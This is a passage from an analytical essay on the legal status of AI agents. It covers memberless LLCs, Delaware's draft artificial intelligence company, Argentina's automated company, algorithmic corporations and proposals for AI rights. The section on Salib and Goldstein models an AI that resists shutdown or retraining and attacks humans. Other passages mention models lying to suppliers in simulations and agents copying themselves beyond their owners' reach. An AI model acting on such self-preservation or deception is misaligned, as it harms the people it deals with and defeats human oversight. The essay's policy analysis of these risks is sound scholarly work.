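The businesswoman who set up the bracket-selling agent needed a law that made the agent liable for its own debts, but she could get much the same result by forming a company. If she put $100,000 in the company's bank account and let the agent do the work of a managing director, making every decision, the company would be the party that bought the steel, sold the brackets and owed the damages when the shelves collapsed.

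This also avoids most of the problems that copies cause. The agent might run as four copies on Monday and on a different model by Friday, but the same registered company would still owe the debts. How much the shelving company could collect, and whether anyone could stop the agent, would still depend on who backed the registered company and how easily they could leave.

### A company with no members

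In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allowed a company that no human owned or controlled. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are its "members". State law leaves most of an LLC's internal rules to a private document, the operating agreement. For the bracket business, his method would go like this:

1. The businesswoman forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
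2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the agent decides.
3. She transfers the agent's software and the money to the company.
4. She resigns, under a clause that lets the company continue without members.

The company still exists and owns the money, and it acts on the agent's decisions. The agent can use the company's legal personhood for most commercial purposes without becoming a legal person itself.

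Her resignation is legally doubtful because, under a model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treated this as a rule that an operating agreement can override, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. A judge might find that reading far too literal, since the legislators almost certainly never meant to allow companies without members. One way around the problem is to make two companies each other's only member.

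Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control a company in this way, but thought the results would be mostly bad. An honest business gains little from having no humans in it, because a human-run competitor can use the same software. A criminal business gains much more, because the police have no boss to arrest and nobody in the company fears prison. LoPucki therefore expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism. A company name would also help the software trade without anyone realising it was software.

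He doubted that governments could prevent this. Software can control most kinds of company in most countries, companies can move from one legal system to another, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. States also compete for registrations, so a strict state may lose business to a lenient one. (Congress passed a law in 2021 to make companies report their owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it.)

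LoPucki's prediction depends on agents being able to run a criminal business unaided, and a company with no humans would still have to pass a bank's customer checks. His point about how little governments know seems stronger, but it is mainly an objection to existing company law. A fraudster would be unlikely to ask a government committee for permission to use an AI agent, because anyone can form an ordinary LLC without explaining what will run it.

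### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In June 2026 a committee in Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, proposed a bill that would require exactly that kind of permission. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Bayern's method removes the last member, whereas an AIC must always have exactly one. If the member dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves, and nobody has taken its place, the AIC dissolves too. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest loop. (The draft does not expressly rule out a loop that runs through ordinary companies.)

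The member appoints an AI agent as the company's manager. The manager runs the business and is also its agent in the legal sense. Since a legal agent must normally be a person, the drafters define "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager. If the AIC loses its manager, the member has 30 days to appoint another AI agent and must run the business in the meantime.

At first, AICs would exist only in a "sandbox", a supervised trial. Applicants must be organisations formed under Delaware law and must list every state rule they want to be exempt from. A committee decides which exemptions to grant, but it can't exempt anyone from criminal or consumer protection law, and an AIC can't be a bank. Each test may last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30 months.

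AICs in the trial may deal only with other organisations, not with consumers. Before any dealings, the AIC must give the other side the member's name and contact details, a registration number and the expected end date of the test. It must also disclose the liability shield and explain that Delaware does not endorse the project. A customer who then goes ahead agrees to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which may be far away. People who aren't customers, such as a warehouse worker, get no warning.

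The agent must document each of its actions in a signed record. The draft defines a record to include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output, which is far more than most companies keep about a human manager's decisions. The member must keep these and other business records for at least two years after its part in the trial ends, but the draft doesn't require an outside custodian. When an AIC closes, some creditors have three years from a published notice to sue, so a member could lawfully discard the evidence before the last claims arrive.

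Section 81-103 addresses whose state of mind counts when software makes a contract, the question that divided the judges in *Quoine*. A court would presume that the AIC knows any fact that its agent possesses, retains or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that a prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. If the steel's certificate showed a carbon content that made the steel too brittle for brackets, the AIC could hardly plead ignorance, because the agent had the certificate and could have worked out that the steel was unsuitable.

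The presumption may go too far, because a large language model can in principle derive a great deal of metallurgy and law that no human manager would think of. A defendant can normally rebut a presumption with evidence, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

The law would also presume that outsiders, such as suppliers, know everything in the AIC's public filings, including the statement of purpose that every AIC must have. An AIC has power to act only within that purpose. A supplier who sold 500 litres of paint to an AIC formed to trade in brackets might therefore end up in a dispute over whether the AIC had power to buy it.

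Applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent, and must describe their emergency measures for stopping it. A state official, the Sandbox Administrator, can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The grounds include illegal conduct, business outside the stated purpose and harm to Delaware residents' interests. This is close to what the shelving company needed, which was an official with authority to order a stop and an owner who had agreed in advance to carry it out. But the draft doesn't require applicants to demonstrate that they can terminate the agent, and a sworn statement is weaker evidence than a demonstration. Dissolving the company also wouldn't stop a copy of the agent running somewhere the member couldn't reach.

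### A $2 million judgment

Under § 81-303 of the Delaware General Assembly draft, an AIC's debts are solely its own, and the member isn't liable for them merely because it is the member. The member becomes liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose.

The draft also protects the member from claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent, but only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it did whatever caused the harm. If it wasn't, the claimant still has to prove that the AIC was an instrument or agent.

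Section 81-102 defines adequate capital. The AIC must be able to continue in business and pay its debts as they fall due, and it must have enough capital for the business it does. Its cash or close equivalents, such as short-term securities, must at least equal a minimum amount. Its total assets must exceed that minimum plus all its liabilities, including contingent ones (debts that may never become due). The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State.

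Suppose the minimum is $100,000. Only organisations can join the trial, so the businesswoman has formed an ordinary LLC to be the member, and her LLC has put $150,000 in cash into the AIC. The AIC owes nothing, so its assets exceed the minimum by $50,000 and it passes. Then the shelves collapse, and a court orders the AIC to pay $2,000,000.

If the liability shield works as it would for an ordinary LLC, the claimants share $150,000, or 7.5% of what the court awarded, and the other $1,850,000 goes unpaid. The claimants would get slightly less if the AIC had not paid its $1,000 annual tax, because the state is paid first.

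But the draft also requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" (§ 81-402), and a creditor may enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf (§ 81-403). After the judgment, the AIC's liabilities plus its $100,000 minimum total $2,100,000. It has $150,000, so the member must contribute slightly more than $1,950,000. The AIC could then pay the whole judgment and still have its minimum. Read literally, this duty makes the member pay for everything the shield was supposed to protect it from.

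A court would have to reconcile this with § 81-303, under which the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member could argue that these words forbid a creditor to collect the judgment by calling it a contribution. The creditor could reply that the member owes the top-up as a separate debt of its own, which the legislature expressly allowed creditors to enforce. The literal wording seems to me to favour the creditor—

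though the drafters plainly wanted a shield that works.

The answer matters less than it might, because the member is itself a company. The claimants would collect these amounts, depending on what else the member owned:

| | Member with another $5 million | Member with another $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Court refuses to enforce the top-up | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Court enforces the top-up | $2,000,000 | $250,000 |

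The businesswoman's LLC would be in the right-hand column if she had put little money in it. She would not be liable for its debts, so the claimants would recover only 12.5% of their award. The LLC would probably go bankrupt, which would end its membership and dissolve the AIC. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, but only when they apply. The top-up duty is therefore riskiest for a large company that joins the trial directly, which gives such a company an obvious reason to set up a small subsidiary to join instead.

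The member might also try to avoid contributing by dissolving the AIC as soon as the shelves fell. After dissolution, claimants can recover from the member only what it took out of the AIC while winding it up. Their best reply would be that the duty to contribute had already arisen, because a likely lawsuit is a contingent liability from the day of the accident. But the draft has no method for valuing a contingent liability. If the claimants had an even chance of winning $2,000,000, the liability might count as $1,000,000, as the full amount, or as too uncertain to count.

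The drafters could settle most of this in a sentence. They could limit the top-up to the minimum amount if they want an ordinary liability shield, or drop the shield if they want the member to guarantee the AIC's debts.

### Who wants the AIC, and who doesn't

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the bill's principal drafter, wants the shield. He told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that it is the incentive to join the trial, and compared it to the protection that any LLC's owners have. Asked whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but he didn't think a company would do it.

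Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the public case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that banning companies run by AI would fail, and that without a legal way to operate, these companies would move offshore or onto anonymous networks. A legal entity would give injured people a definite party to bring claims against. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the bill, similarly argues that agents are already trading with no clear party to hold accountable.

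That description fits agents whose users nobody can find, but those users are the least likely to apply. When a known company uses an agent, existing law already treats the company as the party, and all its assets are available to pay what it owes. If the company moved the agent into an AIC, its suppliers would get better records and a clear warning but lose access to most of those assets.

Both authors also have an interest in the bill. John Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the AIC with the state. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. She would chair the committee that admits applicants, serve as Sandbox Administrator or choose one, and set the minimum capital. Taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and according to Spotlight Delaware, she told a June meeting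 that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". A low minimum would attract more AICs and bring in more fees, while many of the losses would fall on people outside Delaware. This doesn't show that she would set the minimum too low, but the draft would be safer if it specified the amount.

Corporate lawyers have been sceptical. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He also reports that law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would provide the intended protection. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that AICs could pose an entirely new challenge for insurers who cover directors and officers. Those policies protect the people who run a company, and the manager of an AIC is software.

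Legislators are not likely to consider the bill until 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need three-fifths of each house.

### Argentina's automated company

President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a draft general companies law, the *Ley General de Sociedades*, at the end of May 2026. Under article 14, a company is "automated" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human workers for its ordinary operations. It must declare this in its founding document and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its systems harm anyone, the company is liable with its own assets.

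Article 14 contains nothing else, so it does not require minimum capital, insurance, a signed log or an off switch. Under the draft's general rules, the members of a company risk only what they have promised to contribute. If an automated company with $150,000 owed $2,000,000 for the shelves, its members would ordinarily owe nothing beyond those contributions.

A court could still make them pay under article 3, which lets judges look behind a company that people have used to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate other people's rights. The claimant need not prove intent to defraud, so in that respect article 3 helps claimants more than Delaware's exception for fraud. But article 3 requires courts to apply it narrowly, and merely starting a risky business with too little money might not be enough.

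The public register would list the company's members but not its accounts or other financial information, so a supplier deciding whether to ship 1,000 brackets on credit would have to find out elsewhere whether the company could pay.

Under Argentina's draft law, an AI agent could not found a company alone, although press reports have made the plan sound more radical. Article 1 requires one or more persons to promise contributions before a company exists, and article 14 covers only the types of company in the same law. According to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), human shareholders would be optional. They are optional in the sense that the persons required by article 1 can be other companies.

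The law would also create a more autonomous form of company, modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. Stanciuc reports that such a company would still need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Once the company is properly registered, it takes over those obligations and outsiders can no longer pursue the promoter for them. Someone hurt by falling shelves two years later could claim against the company's assets, but against its human administrators only if they had broken the law, abused their powers or done harm deliberately.

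The bill was still in a Senate committee in August. According to the Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, twelve experts spoke at a hearing on 11 August. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, agreed that the existing law needs to change but thought the bill would serve only to free business owners from responsibility. The head of the government's financial intelligence unit replied that the bill keeps and strengthens the controls on money laundering. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) also describes specialists disagreeing in a committee debate. In September, Milei promised "limited liability" for AI companies at the United Nations and to business audiences, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026).

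A rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would keep the automated company but require it to always have a named person, living in Argentina, who answers for the lawful operation of its systems and for its obligations to workers, consumers and the tax authorities. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance, and every automated company would have to keep records from which an auditor could reconstruct important automated decisions.

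The bill also sets an unusual penalty for leaving the human's post empty for more than 30 days. The company loses its limited liability for obligations that arise during the vacancy, and the administrators, along with any members who agreed to the vacancy or tolerated it, must pay those obligations personally. If the shelves collapsed on day 40, they could have to pay the $2,000,000 themselves. Appointing someone on day 41 would restore limited liability only for later debts.

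This gives owners a strong reason to keep the post filled, but not necessarily with someone who could pay $2,000,000 or who understands the agent. A company might hire a retired clerk to hold the post in name only. The insurance requirement would probably help victims more, but the bill doesn't say what size of company it applies to, leaving that to later regulations.

Sebastián Heredia Querro, an expert at the Senate hearing, warned that Argentine entrepreneurs leave because the laws of places like Delaware suit them better. In Delaware, supporters of the AIC warn that business will go offshore. LoPucki predicted this sort of competition, which makes strict capital rules harder to keep in either place.

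### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes a company for AI agents with a different purpose. Their "algorithmic corporation" is meant to establish which AI did something. Humans would own the company and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court.

Every act an AI system performs for the company carries a digital certificate linking the act to the company and, through the company, to its human owners. In the story about the hijacked home networks, a certificate on the approval of the route would have led the FBI to a company and its owners. The certificate provides thin identity, with the usual limits of a signature. The scheme does little about uncertified agents unless other people refuse to deal with them.

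Arbel and colleagues also claim that this arrangement will produce the coherent units that thick identity requires, without a court having to define them. An AI system that can act in the company's name can spend the company's money. If agents need resources to pursue their goals, as Arbel and colleagues believe, each has a reason to share control of the company with systems that have the same goals and to exclude the rest. Over time, the systems acting under one company's certificate should come to have compatible goals. A fine on the company would then set back all of them.

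If the factory's bracket-purchasing copy cares only about brackets, it may spend money that the paint copy needs, and the paint copy would do better in a separate company. If all four purchasing copies care about keeping the factory stocked, they lose nothing by sharing a company and gain from sharing information. In either case, a cheated supplier could pursue the company and reach the right copies without knowing anything about their goals.

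This argument is ingenious, but it requires agents to guard money consistently and recognise which other agents share their goals. Claudius, the shopkeeper that kept giving discounts, was bad at guarding money. Humans can't yet read an agent's goals reliably, so it isn't obvious that other agents can. Owners might also set the boundaries between companies to limit their own liability. The factory, for example, might put its four copies in four companies to limit its losses, regardless of the copies' goals. The certificates would still be useful, since an act can be traced to a company even if the agents in it have different goals.

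### Who pays, who can stop it and who is named

| | Who pays for harm? | Who can stop the agent? | Who is named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC, and perhaps its member through the top-up duty | The member, the Sandbox Administrator or committee, and a court by dissolving the AIC | The member, which in the trial is always an organisation |
| Argentina's automated company | The company, and its members only if a court looks behind it | Whoever runs the company under ordinary company law, with no special power for officials in article 14 | The company's members and administrators |
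| Algorithmic corporation | The company, with ordinary limited liability for its owners | The owners by closing it, or a court by taking its assets | The company on every act, and through it the human owners |

Delaware has the best arrangements for stopping an agent, but its public filings might not name any human. An AIC's certificate of formation must name the member and may contain nothing beyond a short list of items. If the member is an LLC, a supplier who looks up the AIC finds the name of another company. The AIC's registered agent, a firm that accepts court papers for it, has contact details for a human representative, and the committee knows more. The warehouse worker's lawyer could probably get a name eventually. By contrast, the whole purpose of an algorithmic corporation's certificate is to trace an act to a human owner.

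None of these companies belongs to the agent that runs it. In Delaware, the operating agreement binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member can enforce it, and only the member can sue in the AIC's name. The member can also withdraw any money above the capital requirement, replace the agent or close the company. The bracket seller would send invoices in the company's name but would have no claim of its own to anything in the company's account.

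## Should the agent itself ever be the legal party?

When the bracket seller trades through a company, the company owns the money and somebody else owns the company. A stronger proposal removes the company, so the agent would own the account, sign contracts as itself and owe its own debts, and an unhappy customer would sue it directly. People have supported versions of this for different reasons, and the case for it depends a good deal on the reason.

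### An artificial trustee

Solum (1992) asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit. If a woman leaves $500,000 in trust for her grandson, the trustee becomes the legal owner of the money, invests it and pays him the income, and he can sue if the trustee does this badly. A trustee is therefore a party in its own right, though it isn't supposed to keep the profits.

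Solum imagines the change happening gradually. Software first helps a human trustee invest and pay out money. Then people who set up trusts start telling the trustee to follow the software's advice, because trusts whose trustees overrule it do worse. By then, one human signs the papers for thousands of trusts. Eventually somebody leaves the human out, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees occasionally steal.

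One objection is that an AI couldn't answer for its mistakes. Solum replies that it could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. But insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can send a program to jail. Whether that matters depends on why we punish. If the purpose is deterrence, Solum sees no need to deter a program incapable of stealing. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, punishing a program seems to make no sense, which he regards as a deeper problem. But courts convict companies of crimes, even though it is far from clear that a company can deserve punishment.

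Solum's point about deterrence fits modern AI poorly. He had in mind a program that simply carried out the terms of the trust, and he noted that a more intelligent one might commit crimes on its own initiative. The models that lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations are closer to the second kind, so a modern AI trustee would need someone to monitor it.

A second objection is that a trustee needs judgment. Suppose a trust requires its trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then there is a revolution. Solum pictures the program cheerfully buying more of them at bargain prices. A trustee may also have to be fair between a widow who needs more income now and the children who will inherit whatever is left. If someone sues the trust, the trustee has to decide when to settle and whether its own lawyers are running up the bill. (Solum adds that human trustees are often bad at this.)

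In 1992 nobody knew how to build a program that could handle unexpected events. Current models would detect that a government had fallen and stopped paying its debts, but it is harder to know whether a model would treat a widow and her children fairly for thirty years.

Solum proposes writing simple trusts and having a human take over if something unexpected happens. Critics might say that this human is the real trustee. Solum answers that an AI could run thousands of trusts and need help with only a few, or none, and that it would be odd to call someone the trustee of the rest when they had never heard of them.

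American trust law has no category for trustees who can handle only simple trusts, so legislators would have to create one. Solum thinks they should only if the AI would not leave a trust without help whenever somebody sued it. A similar status might let the purchasing agent buy brackets up to the value of its own fund. That arrangement could work, but it would require a named person ready to take over.

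### Europe's "electronic persons"

European politicians were more interested in compensating victims. In May 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations. In February 2017 the full Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider the idea as a long-term option. Other options in its resolution included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund.

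Making a robot a legal person adds little to the other items on the list. An electronic person with no money can't compensate anybody. If the robot has insurance or a fund, the law can let victims claim on that directly, without making the robot a person.

More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. They argued that existing models for legal status, including the company and the trust, assume that there are human beings behind the entity. The Commission never proposed a law to create electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution on AI liability which found it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. It recommended that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable and, as in the earlier proposal, be required to carry insurance.

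### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the much more ambitious argument that giving future AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage would make them less likely to attack humans.

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. It can predict what people will do, and it might win a fight with them but can't be sure. Under current law, somebody owns this AI and may switch it off or retrain it at will. An owner who discovers its goals has good reason to do either, and the AI has good reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a two-player game between humans and AI.

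| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each player whatever the other does. It brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

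The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. That order comes from four assumptions: a successful attacker can use what the loser would have used, attacks destroy some of what there is to win, attacking is better than being left defending, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein also treat all of humanity as one player and all AI systems as another.

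Protecting the AI from deletion is a fragile remedy. In the second version of the game, people exploit the AI's labour but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, while they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war that would bring it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, and they would do better by leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that lowers their own payoff.

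Contracts are different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein suggest many small deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, rather than a contract not to attack, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts. The AI would need property rights and a right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could take what it earned. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

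### How much trade is enough?

That sum depends on the model's assumption that an attack fixes each side's total for the whole game. An AI that earns 6,000 by trading and then attacks ends up with 5,000, so it has no reason to attack late. A real AI would presumably keep at least some of its earnings. If it kept them all, it would compare the 5,000 from an attack only with the value of future deals, and would need at least 1,667 deals ahead of it at all times. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace depends on there being no fixed number of deals. An AI that expected its owner to replace it next month would give up little future trade by attacking.

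They also ignore discounting, the preference for having things sooner, and write that including it would generally just mean more deals. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and an attack is always better. The discount has to be below 0.06% a deal. (Bigger deals would help. If each were worth 30, the limit would be 0.6%.)

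Even with enough trade, each side still does better to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise this, and call the new game a stag hunt, in which cooperation pays best but only if the other player cooperates too. How much trust it takes depends on how much trade is worth:

| Total value of trade to the AI | How likely must it think it is that humans will stay peaceful? |
|---|---|
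| 5,001 | More than 99.9% |
| 6,000 | More than 50% |
| 10,000 | More than about 17% |

For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People would be giving up work they could have taken without paying, so an AI would have some evidence that the grant was sincere.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to eventually become better than humans at every useful task, but they think trade could continue. In their example, an AI that wants only to find prime numbers is short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than people can, but it would rather use that computing power to find primes, so it hires people to do the maintenance and pays them in vaccine formulas. This works because people don't need advanced chips to live. If the AI were short of energy instead, it would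 be in its interest to take the world's power supply and, they write, "let humans starve in the dark".

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to AI agents, because neither side in those cases could copy itself or expected to become far more capable than the other within a few years.

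Property could also help an AI become that capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as logging what it uses computing power for and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would not give the AI rights to copy itself, improve itself or keep its affairs private. If the AI did something frightening anyway, they expect people would take the rights back.

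Making the rights easier to revoke would make people safer if the experiment fails, but an AI could rely less on those rights. Salib and Goldstein's best reply is that people would keep the rights in place because they also profit from the trade, which seems plausible for as long as they do.

None of this gives much direct support to making the purchasing agent a party now. Salib and Goldstein think that giving rights to an AI that people can reliably control would not raise or lower the risk of catastrophe much, so the safety argument for giving such systems rights rests mainly on the value of starting early.

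### When nobody owns the agent

The practical case for separate status is strongest when there is nobody else to sue. An owner's death doesn't usually create this situation. If the businesswoman dies, her heirs ordinarily inherit the bracket seller's software and money, and if she has no heirs the state normally takes them. Her executor can then shut the agent down, but may not be able to if she set it up under a false name or nobody knows it exists. Leibo and colleagues add that an agent may use open-source code from contributors all over the world, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

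Suppose the bracket seller has $60,000 in its account and no owner anyone can find. It owes a factory $40,000. Customers have also paid it $30,000 for brackets it hasn't shipped, which it could buy for $15,000. A court has three main options.

| | What the court does | What happens to the $70,000 of claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship | Appoints someone to supervise the agent and wind up its business | The customers get their brackets and the factory its $40,000, with $5,000 left for the guardian | Few agents can afford a guardian, who also has to understand them |
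| Seizure | Takes the account and divides it | Everyone gets about 86 cents on the dollar, less costs | The court has to be able to reach the money |
| Compulsory shutdown | Orders the hosting company to switch the agent off | Nobody gets anything until somebody opens the account | Copies may be running elsewhere |

Guardianship has the most unusual precedents. People act for the Whanganui River, and Solum mentions a 1920s Indian case in which the court appointed counsel for a family idol while relatives fought over its custody. Guardianship gives the best result for the bracket seller, as long as the agent is honest and the guardian charges little. If the agent has been selling dangerous steel, a court should stop it immediately and deal with the money after someone has secured the records.

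A court could do any of these things without making the agent a legal person. It can take charge of property whose owner is missing, much as it can arrest a ship. But it can't easily explain who was bound by the agent's contracts. In many legal systems, a human agent's authority ends when the principal dies, at least once the agent knows of the death. If the bracket seller takes an order a year after its owner dies, the customer's contract might be with the owner's estate or with nobody.

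Leibo and colleagues would fill this gap by giving such agents a form of legal personhood. A court would then always have a defendant, and could seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. They are right that the law needs an answer in advance, because a missing owner can't supply one. A narrower rule would make an ownerless agent's contracts binding up to the value of whatever it controls. Creditors would have a claim on those assets, as Stichus's creditors did on his fund, and legislators wouldn't have to change anything else about the agent's status.

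Either rule would have to keep the owner liable if she were later found. Otherwise she could remove her name from the files, keep collecting the profits in secret, and leave her customers with a claim on an almost empty account.

### Hiding behind the agent

People who oppose separate status mainly worry that it would be used to escape liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, a computer scientist and two lawyers, gave this warning in 2017. They thought the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighed any moral interest the status might protect.

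People already limit their liability by splitting a business among several companies. In the New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was hit by a taxi whose owner was a company with two taxis and the minimum insurance, $10,000. According to the victim, Carlton had divided his fleet among ten such companies. The state's highest court held that this alone wasn't enough to make Carlton personally liable, though it let the victim amend his claim. If agents could be legal parties, an owner could divide liability among them with less effort, because copying an agent ten times takes a few seconds, while each company has to be registered.

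Supporters can fairly reply that the case shows a fault in company law that will remain even if legislators refuse to create AI persons, but that fault is a poor reason to add a cheaper way of doing the same thing. Legislators could require courts to treat all of one owner's agents as a single debtor, as Zucca recommends, but a court that could find the owner could usually make her pay directly.

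Desai and Riedl would always hold people responsible for what an agent does. When the agent has a known and solvent owner, this is better for creditors, because they can collect from all of the owner's assets. A manufacturer that wants to limit its risk can already agree on a liability cap with its suppliers or form a company.

Their position is less helpful when no responsible human can be found, or when the human is bankrupt. The law can reduce such cases by requiring hosting companies and marketplaces to check who is behind each agent, but it can't eliminate them. Someone who suffers a loss in one of these cases gains little from a rule that holds a missing person responsible.

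### Owing money and having rights

Many objections to AI personhood are objections to giving AI systems the rights of human beings. Solum treats that question separately. After discussing an AI that serves as a trustee, he imagines one that claims nobody may own it, citing the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Opponents could argue that only humans have such rights, that the AI lacks consciousness, feelings or a soul, or that people own whatever they make. These arguments have little to do with whether an agent can pay for the goods it orders. Solum also warns that the constitutional rights of companies don't show that an AI should have any, because companies may have them only to protect the people who own them.

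Consciousness is central to human-like rights, and nobody knows how to test for it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the resulting dilemma in *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019). We will sometimes sacrifice human lives for "empty shells" if we give full rights to machines that don't deserve them, and we will commit the moral equivalent of slavery and murder if we refuse those rights to machines that do.

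Two more objections are that people might lose control of AI systems and that AI systems can copy themselves. Like the objection about consciousness, they count more heavily against human-like rights than against a limited commercial status. A supplier doesn't need its debtor to be conscious. Copying is a severe problem for voting, since an AI that copied itself a million times could have a million votes, but it is more manageable for debts if each debt attaches to a fund.

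Loss of control is harder to set aside. An agent that can own unlimited property can buy computing power and influence, even if it can't vote. A commercial status would therefore need to limit what the agent may own and spend money on, and leave courts free to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein propose a broader status, under which an AI could sue people who damaged it, and they include deletion among the harms it needs protection from.

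| Argument against | Does it count against a limited commercial status? | Does it count against human-like rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners will hide behind the agent | Yes, it is the main objection | Only slightly |
| The agent may not be conscious | No | Yes, unless the rights have another purpose |
| People may lose control | Yes, if the agent can accumulate wealth or resist shutdown | Yes, strongly |
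| Agents can copy themselves | Yes, but funds and common control rules reduce the problem | Yes, for votes and anything else that everyone gets one of |
| AI rights may dilute human rights | Hardly, since companies already own property and make contracts | Yes |

The second row has an exception because some people defend rights for AI for reasons unrelated to its inner life. Solum points out that the value to human listeners could justify an AI's freedom of speech. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights from consciousness, and one of its arguments is that rights would counter the power of the companies that control AI systems. The paper also considers the objection that legal duties alone could achieve the same goals. Duties are nearly enough for the bracket seller, provided that somebody holds money to pay its debts.

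### Laws that rule it out

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and for other things, including bodies of water and weather.

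As those lists suggest, legislators were concerned about more than AI. Liebman (2026), a law professor who works on animal rights, calls these laws "nonpersonhood statutes" and examines what they mean for animals and ecology as well as for AI. A river like the Whanganui could not become a legal person in Utah, even if local people regarded it as one.

Newer bills focus on AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and owning property. It would also bar them from serving as company directors or managers, and make their owners and users responsible for the harm they cause. A bill filed in Oklahoma for the 2026 session would also rule out personhood for AI.

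These laws differ in how they affect businesses. Idaho's ban does not apply to companies, so a company that lets an AI agent make all its decisions remains a legal person there. The Ohio bill would stop an Ohio company from appointing the agent as its manager. Utah's rule against recognition could affect trade with other places. If another country made the bracket seller a legal person and the seller sold bad steel to a builder in Salt Lake City, a Utah court might have to treat the seller as property and look for its owner.

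A legislature can repeal any of these laws, but until it does, they prevent judges from creating AI persons case by case, which is useful if the decision belongs with elected politicians. But a ban on personhood doesn't provide a defendant when the owner is missing. The Ohio bill assigns responsibility to owners and users, and the builder would still have to find one of them.
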